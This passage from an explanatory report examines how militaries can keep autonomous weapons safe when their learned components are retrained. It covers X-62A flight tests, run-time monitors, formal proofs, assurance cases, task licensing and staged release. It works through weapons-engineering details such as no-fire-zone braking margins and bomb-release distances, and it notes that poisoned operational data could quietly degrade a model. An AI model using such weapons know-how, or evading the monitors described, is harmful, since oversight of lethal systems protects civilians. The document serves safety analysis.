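The agents also had to follow rules about their weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Pentagon summary that lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire among the requirements the team tested. These are close to the no-fire zone in the convoy example, and their results would be the most relevant part of the programme, but the public accounts do not give any. They also do not report how many earlier tests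 the team reran after a change, or how many of those failed. The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop whether the agent or the human won the dogfight.

### Chosen conditions

Test pilots choose their conditions carefully. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a safety analysis, describes tight limits on planned flights of a wingman aircraft controlled by a neural network. All flights would take place by day and in clear weather. The team would plan and simulate every scenario before take-off, and script some of them. A human would fly the aircraft to and from the test range.

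*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that, by 2025, the X-62A flights had not included real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air-to-air combat. A learned component is most likely to encounter something unlike its training data under these conditions.

The number of flights is also small. Even 21 faultless flights of a single version, under randomly chosen conditions, would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 13 percent of flights go wrong. The X-62A's 21 flights did not test a single version, because its software kept changing.

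Later flights have filled some of the gaps. In September 2024 the school tested a system that keeps an aircraft within set limits by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system completed all 14 test points. In some of them a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which is a much harder test than flying normally near them. But a human was flying, so the trial did not show how the system copes with a learned agent that has just changed.

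By 2026 the X-62A also had a real sensor, an infrared pod. In a campaign called HAVE HEAT, a learned agent used live data from the pod to steer the aircraft towards a T-38 training jet. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights but not the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The flights also covered only one type of target over one test range, a narrow sample of what an infrared sensor might see in a war.

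A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested stronger limits on what agents may do. The Air Force completed both campaigns in about three months and credited the aircraft's modular design for the speed. The Air Force's next steps include adding a modern radar and communications that would let several aircraft work together. Each new sensor will give the agents more data that may differ from the simulator's.

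### Aircraft without a safety pilot

The X-62A's flights are meant to prepare for uncrewed aircraft. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has planned for more than a thousand of these drones.

Testing on that scale needs a routine that ordinary test units can follow. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard and repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and one speaker told its committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The X-62A campaigns show what a specialist school can do with a single aircraft, which only three people were qualified to fly from the back seat in late 2022.

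*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is nevertheless setting up a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, due to start work by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build and sustain such systems rapidly. The command will probably have to retest many versions of many agents.

None of those agents will have a pilot in the back seat. An operator on the ground could still watch, but the link may fail, and Kendall doubted that watching would help much in a fight. An AI reacts so much faster than a person, he said in December 2023, that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". An uncrewed aircraft can keep the automatic limits, but a limit on height or speed does not detect that a retrained agent has picked the wrong target. The X-62A always flew with a person aboard who might have noticed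 such an error.

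## Safeguards that do not depend on retesting the learned part

The Air Force could fly new agents in the X-62A within hours because conventional flight controls and a person in the back seat could take over. An uncrewed weapon has no one aboard to do this, so its designers need other safeguards. These range from simple monitors to mathematical proofs, and each covers something that rerunning old tests on a retrained model does not.

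### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Run-time assurance uses a simple, separately verified monitor to override a complex component when it is about to leave safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, sends a command. The monitor lets the command through unchanged if the vehicle would still be safe after carrying it out. Otherwise it switches control to a backup that can perform only a few simple recovery manoeuvres.

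*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) cites an early paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on using this design, known as Simplex, for "safe online control system upgrades". Because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, Hobbs and colleagues hold that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change that controller. They also warn that a monitor does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

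"Safe" has to mean more than that no violation has happened yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The monitor therefore has to act well before a violation, while the backup can still prevent it.

For the convoy drone and its no-fire village, suppose commanders also forbid the drone to fly over the village. The drone has rotors and can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor takes half a second to react, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. Because the guarantee has to hold for any agent, the engineers assume that the learned software spends that half second accelerating straight at the village. At a speed of v metres per second, the drone covers 0.5v + 0.625 metres before it starts to brake, and then (v + 2.5)²/10 metres while braking:

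| Speed towards the village | Before braking | While braking | Position error | Monitor must take over at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 5.6 m | 15.6 m | 5 m | 27 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.6 m | 50.6 m | 5 m | 67 m |
| 30 m/s | 15.6 m | 105.6 m | 5 m | 127 m |

Developers can test this rule with an ordinary regression suite. One test flies the simulated drone toward the village at 30 metres per second and checks that the monitor has taken over by the time the drone is 127 metres away. Another checks that the monitor has not taken over at 200 metres. Developers can retrain the agent every week without changing the expected results.

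A change to the aircraft can invalidate the safeguard. If a heavier bomb load reduces braking and acceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 149 metres to stop at top speed, and the old setting could let it fly 22 metres into the village. Wind has a similar effect. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this by treating uncertainty as a separate design problem.

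A drone kept outside the village can still drop a bomb into it, because the bomb keeps moving forward as it falls. A bomb dropped from 80 metres at 30 metres per second falls for about four seconds and travels roughly 121 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. If released just as the monitor took over, it would land six metres short of the village. To keep the 200-metre margin from the earlier scenario, a second monitor would have to block any release within 321 metres of the village at that speed and height. It would need only the drone's height, position and velocity.

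A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be something like a safe circling pattern. The designers must also decide when the monitor should return control to the agent. If it does so as soon as the drone is safe, an agent that keeps heading for the village will cause rapid switching between the two controllers. Keeping the fallback in control until the drone has flown well clear avoids this but interrupts the mission for longer.

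### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for this approach comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. It predicts an F-16's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and, at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

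Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it predates the latest rescue. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The laboratory believes the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, or nearly three quarters of the total.

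That percentage is an estimate by an organisation that helped develop the system, and neither page gives the number of needless activations or missed rescues. The rescues are still strong evidence, because a pilot, like a neural network, cannot be verified line by line, and Auto GCAS works without any model of what the pilot will do. But preventing collisions with the ground is an unusually easy task, because terrain does not move and everyone agrees that aircraft should not hit it.

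The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore wanted it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which it could still save the aircraft. They based this limit on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Crews will likewise look for a way to disable a weapon's monitor if it often blocks legitimate shots.

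Monitors also cost money to test. During work on the fiscal 2019 defence bill, the Navy's programme manager said that installing an automatic ground collision avoidance system on the Super Hornet would not be difficult but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground" (Defense Daily, *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*). In November 2025 the Navy's system still only warned the pilot, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week reports that the Navy will now begin installing the automatic version.

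The monitor itself also needs checking. Hobbs and colleagues point to simple switching logic and pre-planned manoeuvres, which are easier to verify, and to mathematical proof. The monitor's inputs need checking too. If the navigation unit has failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the monitor adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another way in.

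### Keeping the old suite for the old code

A monitor is of little use if an update to the classifier can corrupt the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. Code isolation prevents this by separating safety-critical software from the rest. The Department of Defense also recommends separate development environments, full testing for changes to critical modules, and limited testing for changes to noncritical ones. It expects most changes to be noncritical, so most could go through quickly.

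Suppose the convoy drone's boundary monitor and bomb interlock run on their own processor and have 2,000 regression tests. The classifier runs on another computer and can send only a short message containing a proposed target, a confidence and a time. When developers install new weights, engineers confirm that the software on the safety processor is identical to the approved baseline. They then test the connection with late messages, impossible coordinates and a flood of a million proposals. They may rerun the 2,000 tests anyway, since that takes little effort, but they don't have to write new ones.

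The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' exemption for partitioned non-safety software also relies on isolation. However, isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design. It would be hard to add to a missile whose software all runs on one small computer.

Isolating a classifier that selects targets does not make it "noncritical", however well engineers do it, because the classifier's errors can still cause deaths. Isolation only protects the other functions from the classifier, so a programme can't use it as a reason to give a retrained classifier limited testing.

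The other problem is that the monitor and the learned part may share a sensor. If an enemy jams GPS, the drone may find its position by using another neural network to match camera images to a map. The boundary monitor then depends on a learned component, and retraining that component could shift the village boundary by 50 metres even though the monitor's code hasn't changed. Engineers could use motion sensors alone, but the errors from these sensors accumulate. If the position error grows by two metres per second, five minutes without GPS adds 600 metres to every distance in the table.

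### The target is not a position or a speed

A monitor can check position, speed and arming state because conventional instruments measure them, but those instruments can't measure whether a vehicle is a lawful target. To block an attack on an ambulance, the monitor would have to recognise the ambulance, which takes the same kind of perception that the retraining has put in doubt.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors concentrated on the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. Its framework also checks whether high-level commands would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks would be valuable for the convoy drone, but they involve only geometry and arithmetic.

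Some designs do guard against faulty perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on cooperative run-time assurance, cites an earlier paper called *Perception Simplex*, which aims at verifiable collision avoidance even when obstacle detection fails. A car can use a crude backup sensor because it only has to detect that something solid is in the way, and the decision to brake is much the same for a van or a wall. A weapon's decision to fire depends on what the object is, so the same kind of backup would not be enough.

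One safeguard is to add a second classifier and allow an attack only if both agree. The benefit depends on how often they make the same errors. Suppose each mistakes one ambulance in 100 for a military truck. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake for one ambulance in 10,000, but independence is a poor assumption, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong for one ambulance in 200, which only halves the error rate. A different kind of sensor should help more than a different network, because smoke that hides a red cross from one camera hides it from any network that uses that camera.

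A better response is to restrict the situations in which the classifier's errors can kill anyone. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting the types of target that autonomous weapons attack, and where, for how long and in what situations militaries use them. US Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and to stop or get input from the operator if they cannot.

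A monitor can enforce limits on time and area without recognising any objects, and these limits can greatly reduce the risk of mistakes. Suppose the classifier misidentifies one ambulance in 100. On a mission over a town where it sees 50 ambulances, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40 percent. If commanders allow attacks only for 20 minutes over a desert road where it sees an ambulance on one mission in 50, the chance falls to one in 5,000. This reduction comes from the limits, so it survives retraining unless the update makes the classifier much worse. But it depends on people knowing who uses the road. If families start fleeing along it ten minutes into the mission, the area limit no longer protects them.

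Limits on target type work best when a simple measurement separates targets from everything else. The ship's gun that fires only on tracks closing faster than 200 metres per second will not fire on an ambulance. But an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so the gun also has to rely on identification signals. It is harder to find a measurement that separates a military truck from a civilian one.

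Human approval adds a check that doesn't rely on the network's perception. If the network mistakes one ambulance in 100 for a target, and a person examining each proposed target catches nine in ten of those mistakes, only one ambulance in 1,000 is approved as a target. The person needs time, an adequate picture and a reason to doubt the label. An update can weaken that doubt because operators may trust the new version as much as the old one, a danger that Srivastava and colleagues described. Crews should therefore see examples of the negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, before they use an update.

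All these measures rely on holding fire as the safe fallback. Holding fire is usually safe for a drone that attacks trucks, but if a ship's gun doesn't fire at an incoming missile, the crew may die.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) presents formal verification as a complement to physical testing, because comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

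A very small network is enough to see how a proof works. Its only input, x, lies between 0 and 5, and its output is a warning score that must never fall below 1. One neuron computes x − 2 and the other computes 3 − x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the score is the sum of the two. There are three cases:

- if x is below 2, only the second neuron is active and the score is 3 − x, which is more than 1
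- if x is between 2 and 3, both are active and the score is exactly 1
- if x is above 3, only the first is active and the score is x − 2, which is again more than 1

These cases cover every possible input, so the proof is complete. Suppose retraining changes the 3 in the second neuron to 2.5. For any x between 2 and 2.5, the score is now 0.5 and the property is false. A regression suite that tests x at 0, 1, 4 and 5 would still pass, with scores of 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. The old proof no longer applies because it used the 3.

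Each neuron of this kind is either active or not, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool that avoids examining most of these cases. They tried it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which 45 networks of 300 neurons each replaced very large decision tables. Each network takes five numbers, such as distance and speed, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

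One property concerned another fast aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in this situation. For some other properties, the tool found inputs that violated them. Some checks took more than a day each, and others ran out of time.

This was an advance over testing, since no number of simulated encounters could cover every combination of distance, angle and speed. But the proof covers only the network's outputs, and whether the drone avoids the collision also depends on the sensors, the aircraft and the other pilot. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that rounding errors can make a verified network violate its proved property.

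The tools have since become much faster. By 2022 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so size is less of an obstacle than it was. The properties the tools can prove are still narrow. A typical proof shows that a classifier's answer for one stored picture stays the same when any of the pixels become slightly lighter or darker. For the 100-by-100 greyscale picture from the first section, letting each pixel change by up to one shade in either direction allows 3 to the power of 10,000 pictures, far more than anyone could test. But they all look like the same ambulance from the same angle, and a proof about them doesn't cover that ambulance seen from behind.

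More computing power would not remove this limit. To prove that a classifier never mistakes an ambulance for a target, someone first has to define mathematically which pictures show ambulances. Nobody can write that definition, which is why developers trained a network instead. The ACAS Xu properties could be written mathematically because distance and speed already had precise meanings. For weapons, proofs are therefore most promising for the boundary monitor, the interlock and small networks whose inputs are measured quantities.

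A retrained network needs a new proof because any weight may have changed. Shubham Ugare and colleagues showed in 2023 that a verifier can reuse the way it divided the old problem into cases, which saves time when the change is small. It still has to check every case. A programme could run these checks in its pipeline after each retraining, in effect as regression tests that cover whole regions of inputs.

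### Assurance cases and what an update reopens

A programme that uses a monitor, proofs and several kinds of tests needs to show how together they support a claim of safety. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim, such as "the convoy drone will not attack protected vehicles in this area", is broken into smaller claims until tests, proofs or analysis can support each one. The Department of Defense also wants the case to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false.

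For learned components, it recommends AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part.

Because each part of the argument depends on particular evidence, engineers can trace what an update affects. For the convoy drone, the division might look like this:

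| Change | Rework starts at | What can probably stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on the same pictures with a new random seed | Training | Scope, requirements, argument about the data |
| Adding pictures of vehicles in snow | Data | Scope and requirements |
| Fitting a different camera | Data, since the old pictures may no longer resemble what the drone sees | Scope and requirements, after a check |
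| Allowing attacks on trucks as well as tanks | Scope | Very little of the argument about the classifier |
| Carrying heavier bombs | The argument for the boundary monitor, outside AMLAS | The argument about the classifier |

This is more informative than a list of failed tests. If a team retrains the model, the table shows that it must return to verification even if every old test passes, because the evidence about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. The table also shows which evidence is still good, so the team doesn't have to argue again that its pictures represent the desert road, provided the data and the road are the same.

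People can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe system. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod had no neural networks, and a safety case for a classifier has many more places where a weak assumption could go unnoticed.

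The confidence that the whole argument deserves is also hard to judge. If the top claim needs five supporting claims to be true, and each is independently 95 percent certain, the top claim is about 77 percent certain. The Department of Defense lists this problem among the method's limitations, along with the time and money it takes to keep a large case up to date. A programme that retrains its model monthly would need software to trace the links, or the written argument would soon describe a model no longer in use.

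### Licensing a system for particular tasks

Task-based certification limits what the top claim has to cover. Testers certify a drone for particular tasks rather than against every line of its specification. The Department of Defense recommends breaking missions into tasks, testing each in realistic scenarios and adding certifications as the system improves. A drone might first be certified to follow a convoy, then to report vehicles, and only much later to attack tanks on an empty road by day.

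Licensing lets commanders use the parts that work while testers withhold permission for the rest, and it gives the monitor specific conditions to enforce. Testers can also take standards from human training, which already sets out what a competent operator should be able to do. The Department of Defense cautions that suitable human standards may not exist, and that some standards depend on an expert's judgement.

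The analogy with pilots has a serious flaw. An examiner who watches a student make three good landings can infer a lot about the fourth, because people learn landing as a general skill and tend to fail in familiar ways. But a network that follows a convoy in a test may have learned to follow the dust clouds instead of the vehicles, and it may fail when wet ground keeps the dust down. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the failures of many AI models under noisy or corrupted data as brittle and unintuitive, with little theory to explain them.

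Retraining a network on one task can damage its performance on another, whereas a pilot who learns to refuel in the air doesn't usually forget how to land. The network's licence for each task should therefore lapse whenever its weights change, until the new version passes that task's tests again. For each task, 300 random trials are enough to show a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Testing 20 tasks this way would require 6,000 runs per update, which would take 100 hours on one hardware rig at a minute per run.

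That is practical for a quarterly update, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A licence to attack tanks on a desert road shouldn't carry over to a road through a forest. Task-based certification this narrow is useful, but it is closer to a regression suite with conditions attached than to a pilot's licence.

### Monitoring in service and staged release

Some errors will still get through. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continued testing after a system enters service, with data logs, user reports and teams that try to make the system fail. The National Academies endorse an earlier recommendation to monitor operational behaviour at run time.

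Monitoring here means collecting evidence about the learned component over weeks, not overriding it within half a second. It can reveal drift, such as a steady rise in low-confidence answers when winter begins, and damage from retraining. The National Academies warn that new operational data may make a model much worse if someone has corrupted the data, and that this is especially serious if nobody notices. A sudden change in how often a new version reports trucks would be a reason to investigate.

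In a staged release, a few units receive the update before the rest. Suppose a new classifier misidentifies one protected vehicle in 10,000, and each drone meets 50 such vehicles a week. If 1,000 drones receive the update at once, they will make about five mistakes in the first week. If only ten receive it, the expected number over four weeks is 0.2. The damage is far smaller, but there is an 82 percent chance that the trial group makes no mistakes, in which case the programme would send the faulty version to every unit.

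Staged release therefore catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Phone companies can accept this because a bad update to a few thousand phones is a nuisance, and they can withdraw it the same day. With an armed drone, the first detected error could be a destroyed ambulance, which withdrawing the update can't undo.

Developers can get an earlier warning by running the new model in the background. The old version stays in control while the new one receives the same images, and a recorder stores every disagreement. If the new model labels an ambulance a military truck, analysts can find the error before that model has controlled a weapon. A background trial on ten drones would take just as long to encounter such a case, but all 1,000 could take part safely and would probably produce several in the first week. The comparison misses any ambulance that both versions get wrong, and it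 can't show how a new flight policy would have behaved, because the old one chose the route.

Analysts still need to find out what each object really was. A car company can send someone to look at the street the next day, but after a strike behind enemy lines, the only record may be the drone's own video, which was unclear enough to fool the classifier. Jamming may also prevent the drone from transmitting its logs, which are then lost if the enemy shoots it down. Analysts will therefore have the least data from the areas with the heaviest fighting, so a low number of reported errors there is weak evidence that the update is working.
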